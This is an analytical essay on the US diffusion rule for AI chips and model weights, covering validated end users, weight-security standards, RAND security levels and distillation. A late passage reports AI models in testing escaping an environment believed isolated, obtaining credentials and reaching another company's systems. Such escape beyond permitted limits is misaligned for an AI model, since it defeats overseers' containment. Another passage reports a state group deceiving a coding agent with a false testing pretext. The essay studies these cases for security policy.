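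The Center for a New American Security reported "substantial concern among international partners" about the rule's complexity and its broad use of export controls. The rule harmed the United States beyond lost chip sales, because BIS also needs allied governments to investigate smuggling and adopt similar controls. Governments have less reason to help when the rule shows that the United States does not fully trust them.

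### Would buyers have turned to China?

The association argued that the allocations would push foreign customers toward other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure technology. It cited two *South China Morning Post* reports, one that Huawei had presented an Arabic language model and a new data center in Egypt in May 2024, and another that Alibaba Cloud had expanded the AI models and development tools it offered abroad in January 2025.

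These reports show that Chinese companies wanted the business, but not that customers would switch because of the allocations. Huawei expanded in Egypt eight months before BIS released the rule. The association gave no figure for how many AI chips Chinese suppliers could deliver. Cloud companies need chips as much as their customers do, and BIS already presumptively denied Alibaba advanced US chips anywhere in the world.

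In a May 2025 commentary that Longterm Wiki summarizes, Heim argued that China's models were quickly catching up in ability, but that the United States still had a decisive lead in total computing capacity. If so, a Polish company that BIS had refused 20,000 H100s in 2025 would have had trouble finding an equivalent in China, where developers were themselves short of chips.

Chinese open models are not scarce in this way. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that middle-tier countries' incentive to use open models favored China, and that the rule could have helped create the rival set of technologies it was meant to prevent. But companies can run Chinese models on American chips, so a country that adopts these models may still buy American hardware.

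Some defenders of the rule replied that most of the world's AI data centers were already in the United States and other listed countries, so the allocations would affect only a few places. CSIS rejects this defense, which also weakens the case for the allocations, since limits that almost no country would reach would do little to keep frontier training under allied control. The limits mattered most for countries with large data center plans, the customers that American and Chinese suppliers most wanted.

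The association argued more convincingly that buyers would come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier. A company planning a data center in 2025 would want to expand it in 2028, and BIS had not said how many chips it would allow then. The company might buy Nvidia chips for now while paying its engineers to make its software work on Chinese hardware. Sales figures for 2025 would not reflect this, and by the time later figures did, the United States would already have lost much of its leverage.

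## Approved data centers and the validated end-user scheme

A company that wanted thousands of chips in a middle country could avoid the national allocation by becoming a validated end user. If it lacked that status, its supplier had to attach a purchase order to every license application, and a license generally lasted one year. Once BIS approved the company, suppliers could ship to its approved data centers without a license, and its chips counted only against its own quota.

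In the Polish example, the US cloud company's 25,000 chips in Warsaw used half of the country's allocation. If the company had been a validated end user, those chips would have used none of it, and the bank would have had room for all 6,000 of its chips.

### The October 2024 program

BIS's original validated end-user program, which approved end users in advance, covered only China and India. From 2007, the approved companies included the Chinese operations of Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment. On 2 October 2024, BIS added a version for data centers (Federal Register, 2024). It was available in countries where advanced chips already needed a license, except embargoed ones.

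Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and disclose any business with blacklisted parties. They also had to describe their guards, their cybersecurity and how much computing power each type of use would need. According to BIS's announcement of the program, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided which applicants to approve. It also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe and secure use. BIS then issued an approval letter with conditions suited to the risks of the case, and each approval was valid in one country.

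BIS expected this program to produce about ten license applications, which officials could reasonably handle case by case. But the diffusion rule extended the license requirement worldwide, giving many more companies a reason to seek approval, so BIS replaced most of the individual conditions with standard guidelines.

### Universal and national approval

The diffusion rule split data center status into two types.

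| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | Companies from anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau |
| Where they could build | Anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau | One country per approval |
| Quota | A share of the company's total computing power | A fixed amount per country, rising until 2027 |
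| Time for a decision | 30 days for a complete application | No target |
| Conditions | The standard guidelines | The standard guidelines, plus any that BIS added for the location |

A Japanese company could build data centers in Poland, India and Brazil under one approval, while a Polish company needed a separate approval for each country, even Germany.

### What an applicant had to certify

The owner of the chips had to apply for approval. BIS recognized that one company may own a data center while others guard it, own the chips or operate them. An applicant that did not control all of this had to name the other companies and have each one vouch for its part. If another company operated the chips, it needed its own approval of the same type.

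Applicants certified that they would follow the guidelines. Besides the security standard for buildings, networks and staff, these included several conditions about the company itself:

- It had a good record, or a credible plan, on security, export compliance and human rights.
- It had no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence end users as the EAR define them.
- It did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in the embargoed group.
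- It followed US rules on outbound investment, even if it was not American.
- It told BIS about joint ventures with companies from the embargoed group and about owners from those countries, apart from very small stakes in some publicly traded companies.

The condition on suppliers would have made it hard for companies to prepare for a break with the United States. A Gulf cloud company that had bought Huawei's AI chips as insurance against US restrictions would have had to show that it no longer depended on them. This supports the Foundation for American Innovation's prediction that the diffusion rule would separate middle-country companies from Chinese suppliers, at least for companies that wanted approval.

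Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) advised companies in middle countries to re-examine their compliance programs and their business with embargoed countries before applying. It also warned that several of the regulations they would have to follow use a "high probability" standard. Under that standard, a company can be liable for a forbidden sale if it was aware that the buyer was very likely a military user, even without proof.

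### How quickly approval would come

BIS promised to decide complete universal applications within 30 days "as appropriate", which left it room to take longer. It also promised not to add conditions beyond the guidelines when granting universal approval.

An approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a data center in a new location, and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. BIS could require a license for such moves or set more conditions for entering a country. Large data centers usually take more than six months to build, so the 180-day notice need not have delayed a company that filed it when construction began. But BIS could still add conditions after the company had committed its money.

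The requirements for government assurances were unclear. BIS wrote in the main text that it "may" seek assurances from the government of the country where a national applicant wanted to operate, but its guidelines made a company from a middle country eligible only if the company's own government had an arrangement with the United States. For an Indian company that wanted to build in Brazil, the main text referred to Brazil's government and the guidelines to India's. On the stricter reading, the company could meet every security requirement and still be ineligible because India had no arrangement with the United States.

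If either government later ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of national holders and stop universal holders from operating under their approval in that country. A US company could therefore spend billions of dollars on a data center in Abu Dhabi and then lose its supply of new chips because of a diplomatic dispute. Approval gave companies a larger quota, but it did not fully resolve the complaint that the United States was becoming an unreliable supplier.

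### Reports and inspections

Approved companies had to report twice a year which chips they held and when they had received them. They also had to give BIS a facility-by-facility account of their chips every 1 February and 1 August. This covered parent companies and subsidiaries, and included chips that had failed, gone missing or been sold. Companies had to keep records for five years, admit inspectors, and tell BIS if they stopped meeting any requirement. BIS could revoke the status of companies that did not comply.

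These duties were lighter in one respect than those of October 2024. The original program required every approved data center to submit a list of its customers and a description of how they used its computing power. In the diffusion rule, BIS dropped the description of use from the regular reports and required customer lists only from national holders. The largest US cloud companies would thus have told BIS where their chips were without identifying the customers using them.

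That gap is significant because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without smuggling it. BIS could still ask to see a universal validated end user's records, and the end user had its own duty to check its customers. But officials would have needed a reason to suspect a problem before they knew which records to request.

### Checking location with network response times

National applicants had to explain how they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested using "the ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to time the reply.

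The method works because signals cannot travel faster than light. In optical fiber they cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a secure server in Abu Dhabi pings a chip and gets an answer two milliseconds later, the signal traveled at most about 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within about 200 kilometers. If someone had moved the chip to Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometers away, the answer would take at least 60 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

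A fast answer only proves that some machine is nearby. A smuggler could leave one computer in Abu Dhabi to answer for a thousand chips that had gone elsewhere. To rule this out, each chip would need to sign its answers with a secret key in its hardware. The method also measures only distance, so it cannot always show which country a chip is in. A circle of 100 kilometers around a server in Luxembourg includes parts of Belgium, France and Germany.

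BIS asked applicants for an overview of their ability to verify location and gave ping times as an example, but it did not require ping times or signing keys. This was a sensible way to start with an untried method, but it left officials to judge each proposal without a common standard. Inspectors could count the chips in person, which is slower but harder to cheat.

### Quotas for universal holders

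Under BIS's limits, a company with universal approval could place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one unlisted country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The total included advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

A US company with the equivalent of one million H100s could distribute them like this:

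| Location | Chips | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | At least 500,000 |
| Other listed countries | 250,000 | No separate limit |
| United Arab Emirates | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| India | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Brazil | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Poland | 40,000 | 70,000 |

The company needs at least four middle countries to use its full 25 percent allowance. By then it cannot place more chips abroad, even in Japan or Britain, because half of its total is already outside the United States.

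The limits grew with the total number of chips a company owned. A company would need about 1.43 million chips in all to put 100,000 in the Emirates, and one with ten million could put 700,000 there. The 7 percent limit therefore controlled how much of a company's capacity depended on one foreign government, but not how large a cluster that government could have on its territory. Even 70,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could complete 10^26 operations in 42 days.

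The company could also exceed its limits by shrinking its fleet. If it had scrapped 100,000 old chips in the United States without replacing them, its total would have fallen to 900,000 and its limit in each middle country to 63,000. BIS barred companies from transferring or installing chips beyond the limit, so the company might have been able to leave its existing 70,000 in India, but it could not have added any. It would also have had 500,000 of its 900,000 chips abroad, more than the half that BIS allowed a US company on each reporting date.

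Only chips a company owned counted toward its total, so the US company could have rented more capacity in Abu Dhabi from an approved Emirati owner without using any of its 7 percent allowance.

### Quotas for national holders

A national validated end user had a fixed limit in each country, regardless of how large the company was elsewhere. BIS raised the limit every quarter through 2026 and once more for 2027.

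| Period | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | About 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | About 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | About 320,000 |

These figures are totals for all the chips a company could have under the approval at that time, not new amounts each quarter. Chips that failed, went missing or were sold did not count, so a company could replace them. This addressed the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint about replacements, but only for approved companies.

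Hughes Hubbard & Reed pointed out that a single national holder could get more than six times the allocation for its whole country. Each company had its own limit, so five approved companies in Poland could together have held 1.6 million H100s in 2027, while all of Poland's unapproved buyers would have shared 50,000 under licenses. The law firm expected companies without approval to race each other for that allocation.

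The country allocations therefore capped only the computing power that BIS would allow outside its supervision, not the total in a country. This is easier to defend than a fixed ration for every country, because a large country could have many approved data centers. But it made the security of middle countries' clusters depend heavily on the guidelines. At 40 percent of top speed, 320,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in only about nine days.

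National approval, which companies from listed countries could also seek, could be more generous than universal approval. A US company with one million chips could have put 70,000 in the Emirates with universal approval, or 320,000 by 2027 with national approval. The 7 percent limit under universal approval allowed more than 320,000 chips only if a company owned more than about 4.6 million. Only holders of universal approval had to keep half their computing power at home.

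The company probably could not have combined universal and national status, because BIS applied the percentage limits to any company with universal status. National approval also required a separate application for each country, could carry extra conditions and had no promised decision date. Still, BIS gave its most trusted applicants a reason to choose the status meant for less trusted ones, presumably without intending to.

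### Conditions on training and weights

Under the guidelines, without permission from BIS, an approved company could not use the chips outside the listed countries to train, even in part, a model whose weights were controlled under ECCN 4E091. It also could not rent out computing power to train such a model for a customer based outside those countries.

The second restriction applied even inside the United States. Suppose an Emirati company wanted to train a covered model on rented chips in Virginia. An unapproved US cloud provider would have had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, but could then have gone ahead. A provider with universal status would have needed permission from BIS to provide the training. The approval scheme therefore gave BIS influence over a service that its ordinary licenses did not cover. Providers accepted the restriction in exchange for easier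 access to chips abroad.

BIS allowed approved companies to fine-tune a covered model if the added training used no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. That is far more than most customers need to adapt a model to their own documents, and half the amount that would bring a new model under the controls. BIS did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together. If they did not, a company could have added 20 percent several times and produced a substantially different model.

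Approved companies could store covered weights in the listed countries. In other countries outside the embargoed group, they could store the weights only in a secure facility owned or operated by a company from a listed country. For example, an Emirati company with national approval and 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi could not have kept a covered model's weights in its own data center there, but it could have paid a US company to fine-tune and run the model in that company's Abu Dhabi data center.

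The storage condition could conflict with the training condition. BIS could authorize the Emirati company to train a covered model in Abu Dhabi, but the storage condition had no matching exception, so the company could not have kept the finished weights there. To allow that, BIS would have needed to waive both conditions.

These conditions did more than the quotas to keep middle countries from training frontier models, but they were harder to check. An inspector can count chips, but a training run that breaks the rules uses the same hardware as permitted work and leaves no visible trace. BIS would have depended on the company's logs and on its incentive to keep its validated status. That incentive would have been strong for a cloud company that needed new chips every year, but much weaker if the host government had seized the data center.

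### BIS's capacity and the end of the scheme

National approvals would have brought back country-by-country negotiations if BIS had insisted on an arrangement with each applicant's government. The Carnegie Endowment said the US government lacked the staff for such negotiations. Universal approvals would have been less work, because few companies from listed countries build data centers on this scale and one review covered all of a company's locations. But inspectors would still have had to visit sites around the world.

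To prepare for the scheme, the government announced filing codes for shipments to universal and national validated end users in a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025). The codes let exporters report such shipments, but their existence does not show that BIS had approved anyone to receive them.

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, most companies lost their reason to apply. Approval would have let them avoid a license requirement, which a Polish company, for example, no longer faced, though an Emirati company still did under the older chip controls. The guidelines stayed in the regulations, and an online copy, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still included them in August 2026.

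In November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS removed the data center authorization instead of going back to the October 2024 version. But it kept the idea of approving some buyers in advance. Its new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. According to WilmerHale, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS exempted recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if their suppliers file monthly reports.

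## Security of stored weights and the limits of a transfer control

An export license governs only transfers that a developer chooses to make, and weights can still leak afterward. Early in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to people who had passed a check and signed its terms. Copies soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, *Self-Destructing Models*, 2023). Meta had chosen the recipients, so BIS might well have licensed the same transfers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reports that the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, have leaked irretrievably.

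Henderson and colleagues also cite the researcher Flynn's earlier argument that export controls on general-purpose models would not work because people could break them by the same means they use to pirate software. BIS imposed a control anyway, and it combined licensing with storage requirements. A company that sent weights abroad under License Exception AIA, or stored them abroad as a validated end user, had to keep them in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR.

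### Buildings, networks and staff

BIS built the baseline in paragraph 14 from existing federal standards. NIST 800-53 is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls. FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies approve cloud services, selects controls from that catalog for different levels of sensitivity. FedRAMP's High level is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm.

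BIS required security consistent with FedRAMP High and named nine further controls. Under these controls, a company would limit each employee's access by role, post guards around the clock, run a security operations center and have testers try to get past the building's physical defenses.

Companies also had to give model weights the top rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means treating it as a grave harm if someone copies the weights, alters them or makes them unavailable to authorized users. The confidentiality rating matters most for an export control. Meeting the availability rating can slightly weaken confidentiality, because companies normally keep a service available by storing backups at a second site, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

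BIS gave "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same top rating as model weights. ECCN 4E091 did not cover those techniques, so a company might have had to guard a training method as closely as the weights but would not have needed a license under that entry to send the method abroad.

An outside assessor had to attest each year that the data center complied, and BIS could ask to see the result. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and experience certifying a cloud provider at the High level. This was a real check, but a company can change its network considerably in the year between assessments.

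For physical security, BIS prohibited windows in the rooms holding the servers. The site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time, and it had to follow parts of a Defense Department building standard. BIS also required mechanisms to detect tampering and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

Seizure is a more serious risk abroad than in the United States. RAND cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Guards who respond within 15 minutes would not stop an army. BIS left companies to work out their own procedures and did not require them to be able to erase or lock the weights remotely.

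Paragraph 18 required a company to have a plan to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and a program to detect insiders who might steal or misuse what the center held. BIS did not allow unescorted access to the building for people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based there needed additional vetting.

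Under these tests, an engineer who had spent two years in the Russian army as a young man might have been ineligible for unescorted access, while one who had spent ten years at a Chinese AI company could have passed after extra checks. The exclusion applied only to people entering the building, so a researcher working with the weights from an office elsewhere fell only under the general vetting plan.

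### Slowing the weights down

BIS wrote paragraph 15 specifically for AI. It required companies to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, log how people used their models, store controlled weights on machines that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave.

Limiting the speed of a network's outgoing connections helps protect model weights because the files are so large. An attacker who has broken into the network still has to copy the weights out, and if every outgoing connection is slow, the copying may take long enough for someone to notice.

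Companies had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and determine the output rate each one needed to function. They then had to monitor the output and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer access only through a narrow API secured against extraction.

For the two-terabyte file used as an example earlier, the six-month threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, or some 32,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes a token. A popular chatbot would easily exceed that, so it would have to run through a narrow API. An internal research tool limited to 100 kilobytes a second would not have to, even though someone could use it to remove the entire file in under eight months. BIS presumably expected most tools to stay far below the threshold, because few researchers need that much output.

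RAND suggested a much stricter limit. One of its several proposals for letting researchers work with weights was a server on which they could run any code, as long as total output stayed below, for example, one percent of the weights a year. BIS would have allowed an interface without a narrow API to release almost 200 times as much. Copying our two-terabyte file from a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, as in RAND's example, would take about 570 years.

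BIS also did not specify how large a company should assume the weights to be. RAND warned that a thief could copy just four bits of each weight and still have a model that worked well, which would cut the six-month rate to about 32 kilobytes a second. In some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advised companies to set limits as if the file were no more than a tenth of its actual size.

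Some experts RAND interviewed considered limits on output an extremely useful defense that companies could adopt without restricting legitimate work, but others thought the limits ineffective and very disruptive.

### The compliance date

BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, eight months longer than it allowed for most of the rule. The delay was reasonable because a data center cannot get FedRAMP High certification in a few weeks. But laboratories would have used License Exception AIA to send weights abroad from May 2025, and its security condition referred to those paragraphs, which nobody had to follow until January. Until then, a laboratory could apparently have put its weights in a poorly protected data center overseas.

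Morrison Foerster reported that BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, so neither the gap nor the January date mattered in practice.

### RAND's five security levels

The standard can be judged partly by which attackers it could have stopped. RAND studied this question for AI companies in general. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and searched published records of past attacks.

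RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar from other industries, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, compromising a supplier, bribing an employee or breaking into a building. A few apply only to AI. RAND included a method if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear, or if several experts said that attackers had used it in secret.

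The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. They assumed the target was an average technology company with ordinary defenses. RAND describes the published scores as a rough center of opinion, because many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

RAND defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. It generally placed a defense at the lowest level whose attackers could use the method the defense was meant to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from RAND, reproduces the size of operation that each class could mount.

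| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
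| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND put insiders in the third class with criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money, but they already have access.

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some believed that RAND's measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker. Others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state that had made theft a top priority. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

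### Where the BIS standard falls

BIS did not use RAND's levels, but its requirements can be matched with them.

| BIS requirement | Closest RAND benchmark |
|---|---|
| Yearly attestation by an outside assessor | SL2, which includes an outside review and penetration test |
| Storage on dedicated devices | SL3 |
| Limits on output from interfaces | SL3 as one option, SL4 if hardware enforces them |
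| Program against insider threats | SL3, with a more advanced version at SL4 |
| Security consistent with FedRAMP High | SL4 |

FedRAMP High is one item in a long list of requirements for SL4, so meeting it would not by itself bring a data center to that level. Each of RAND's levels includes everything below it. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, and at most 20 make copies, with several people approving each new copy. The three BIS paragraphs contain no such numbers. At SL4, RAND adds four independent layers of security and limits on output that hardware enforces, so an attacker who controls the software cannot remove those limits.

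SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it. Disk encryption does not protect weights while the model is running, because the chip has to read them. Confidential computing prevents someone who controls the rest of the machine from reading them too. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. BIS did not mention it in the three paragraphs, which was understandable for a standard due to apply in January 2026.

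The BIS standard corresponds roughly to SL3, with some elements of SL4. It would have protected weights reasonably well against criminals, terrorists and many insiders. It would probably not have stopped a determined operation by Chinese intelligence, one of the threats that most concerned BIS. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers could each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. But even an imperfect standard forces a state to spend more on each theft and to risk discovery.

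The two documents are similar enough that BIS may have worked from RAND's report, which came out several months before the rule. They are especially close on storage. At SL3, RAND would keep weights off "devices shared with other organizations," and BIS required storage on devices "not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations." RAND also thanked Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser in the Biden White House, among the experts who contributed ideas.

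This makes some influence plausible but does not establish it. In the three paragraphs, BIS cites standards and guidance from federal agencies but does not cite RAND. Both documents draw on the same federal standards, and keeping sensitive data on dedicated machines is not an unusual idea.

### How secure the laboratories are

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI about data centers and model weights, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker called this a personal estimate and said that the laboratories' levels were not public. It deserves some weight as an informed guess, but less than an audit would.

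If the guess is right, the BIS standard was somewhat stricter than what the laboratories were doing at home, so a thief would have done better to go for the original weights in the United States. (A validated end user might have had to improve its American sites too, because BIS applied paragraph 14 to its data centers without limiting the requirement to those abroad.)

An incident in July 2026 gives some direct evidence of how well one company could isolate its systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report OpenAI's disclosure that several of its most capable models had escaped an environment the company believed was isolated. The models, which OpenAI had been testing with reduced safeguards, obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

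RAND's two highest security levels depend on isolating the place where a company keeps its weights, and in this incident OpenAI, a leading laboratory, was wrong about whether one of its isolated environments was sealed. The incident was not a theft of weights, and it does not show that OpenAI stored its weights badly. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the inadequate isolation and the decision to reduce the safeguards, and they object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue."

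Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the same problem. An internal coding assistant that can read most of a company's code might reveal restricted information to an employee who isn't permitted to see it. BIS's staff rules would not have addressed this, because paragraph 18 covers the vetting of people.

### Attacks are getting cheaper

RAND defined its attackers by their people, time and money, so its security levels protect less if AI lets a small team do the work of a large one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite several signs that this has begun. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

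Tests also show rapid improvement. In July 2026, British and American government testers reported that the strongest closed models broke into a simulated corporate network in six or seven of every ten attempts. The task would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have gotten the same results. The network was also weakly defended.

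A group with $10,000 may now be able to attempt what once took a team of ten professionals. BIS partly allowed for such change by requiring companies, in paragraph 14, to consider their adversaries' capabilities when planning their defenses, but the benchmarks were fixed.

Basic precautions still help a great deal. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and AI does not yet create a way into a well-maintained network. RAND's lower security levels mostly require fixing such weaknesses everywhere, which is tedious but needs no new technology.

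### Making stolen weights less useful

None of these measures helps after a theft. Henderson and colleagues proposed training a model to resist harmful changes even when an attacker has the weights, and they call the result a self-destructing model. During training, the developer simulates an attacker's attempts at fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that those attempts need more data or computation, while trying to preserve performance on legitimate tasks.

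In a test on a small language model similar to BERT, an early Google model, the method largely prevented anyone from adapting the model to identify people's gender from text. It did not harm the model's ability to identify their profession.

The experiment showed that the idea can work for two narrow tasks, which is far from preventing a general model from helping with weapons design. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute could still undo safety training within minutes, which suggests that developers had not yet solved the problem. BIS was right to concentrate on preventing theft.

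### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfectly secure storage of the weights would not prevent distillation from a model's answers, because a company has to send those answers to its customers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods and separately lists model extraction, an attempt to work out the weights themselves from the model's responses.

Transfer limits designed to keep the weights in can't stop a rival from collecting large numbers of the model's answers, because the answers contain far less data. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at four bytes a token, come to eight gigabytes, or one 250th of the two-terabyte weight file. A connection slow enough that copying the weights would take six months could transmit the answers in less than 18 hours. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so generating the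 answers would cost under $10,000, though the developer would charge customers more.

Developers have to look for suspicious customers instead. At SL3, RAND recommends monitoring for unusual numbers or kinds of questions, blocking apparent attempts at distillation and suspending the accounts responsible. It advises companies to combine the records of all their users, since a rival can spread its questions over many false accounts. Rivals are hard to identify because a business with a large legitimate product may also ask a million questions.

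BIS required logs of how people used a model, which would have helped an investigation. It also required companies to secure the narrow APIs against "model extraction attacks," but it didn't say whether these included distillation. RAND's distinction between the two suggests they need different defenses. A company could make it practically impossible to reconstruct its weights and still sell a rival as many model outputs as the rival wanted for training.

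Distillation is an incomplete substitute for theft. A rival needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips to train it and the right questions, and the student model may learn little about subjects the questions do not cover. Even at the tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos estimated, training the student still costs a substantial amount, which a thief with the weights avoids. The thief can also distill the stolen model without the developer suspending his account or limiting the number of questions.

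Distillation still weakens the control considerably. BIS wanted to keep the abilities of closed models from certain countries, but a rival who gets most of those abilities in a cheaper model may not care about the rest. The extent of the problem depends on how often rivals succeed, which is hard to establish from outside. The developer sees the questions a rival sends its model but not what the rival does with the answers, and the rival has a strong reason not to disclose its training data.

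### Using a model without holding it

Some attackers do not need to copy a model's weights. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in 2025 used Anthropic's coding agent as a customer, telling the agent that it was doing defensive security testing. Storage standards and export licenses for weights would not have stopped the group.

The case is also good evidence for guarding weights. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its servers. If the group had run stolen weights in its own data center, Anthropic could not have detected the campaign or cut off access.

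### Training a rival model

A government that cannot steal a model may be able to train an equivalent. BIS tried to limit this through its chip controls, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which rivaled leading US models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget. They attribute this partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models, though they do not identify those reasoning models as American.

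The saving is smaller than DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million suggests, because that figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

The July 2026 government tests show that independent developers are still far behind the best closed models in cyberattack capability. On the simulated corporate network, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the intrusion once in ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test of writing working attacks against 41 recent software flaws, the most capable closed models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

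A government that already had Kimi K3 would therefore have gained a lot by stealing the best closed model, at least for cyber operations, the only field the tests covered. But Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the second test overall, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model, so the closed model's advantage may not last.

### Are weights the wrong thing to guard?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights," the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, with the help of 20 experts. They argue that some of these insights are more strategically valuable to a thief than any single model, because a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, while stolen weights provide one model that works immediately.

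Weights also lose value quickly. According to the same study, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing a model trained with 10^26 operations would save a thief 10^26 operations at first, but only an eighth as many two years later.

Insights are harder to protect than weights. They exist in code, documents, presentations and employees' memories, and an engineer can give away an important one in a conversation at a party. The study's participants considered such human contacts the most serious threat. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to defend. They are too large to memorize, they sit on a limited number of machines, and most people who work with them do not need to read the whole file.

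Stolen weights also save the thief the cost of training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. In their framework, a company that wants to protect its insights must first secure the underlying models and then add further measures.

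Whether weights or training methods most need protection depends on who might steal them. A terrorist group with no large cluster or engineers to run one could make little direct use of a training method, though it might sell the method to someone who could. The weights would be far more useful to the group. China has engineers, data and a growing supply of chips, so it could use a stolen method to build its own frontier models for years. BIS recognized the value of such methods by giving them the same security rating as weights, but it required that protection only in facilities that had to meet the standard for some other reason.

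## The rescission, from May 2025 to November 2026

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and write a replacement, and it told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS planned to publish a formal notice of the rescission but did not say when it would issue the replacement or what would be in it.

### BIS's stated reasons

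BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and held back American innovation. It also said the rule had created tension with countries it relegated to "second-tier" status, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports. The first reason resembled a complaint a month earlier from SIA (2025), the chipmakers' trade group, which called the controls "sweeping". A European Commission spokesman welcomed the rescission and said EU countries should be able to buy advanced US chips without limits, according to ABC News.

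Neither reason was specific to weights. Second-tier countries mostly wanted more chips. The argument about burdens could apply to weights, but few companies could train a covered model. Mondaq reports no specific objection from BIS to the control on weights. It is unclear from these accounts whether officials thought advanced closed weights were safe to export or had not considered them separately from chips.

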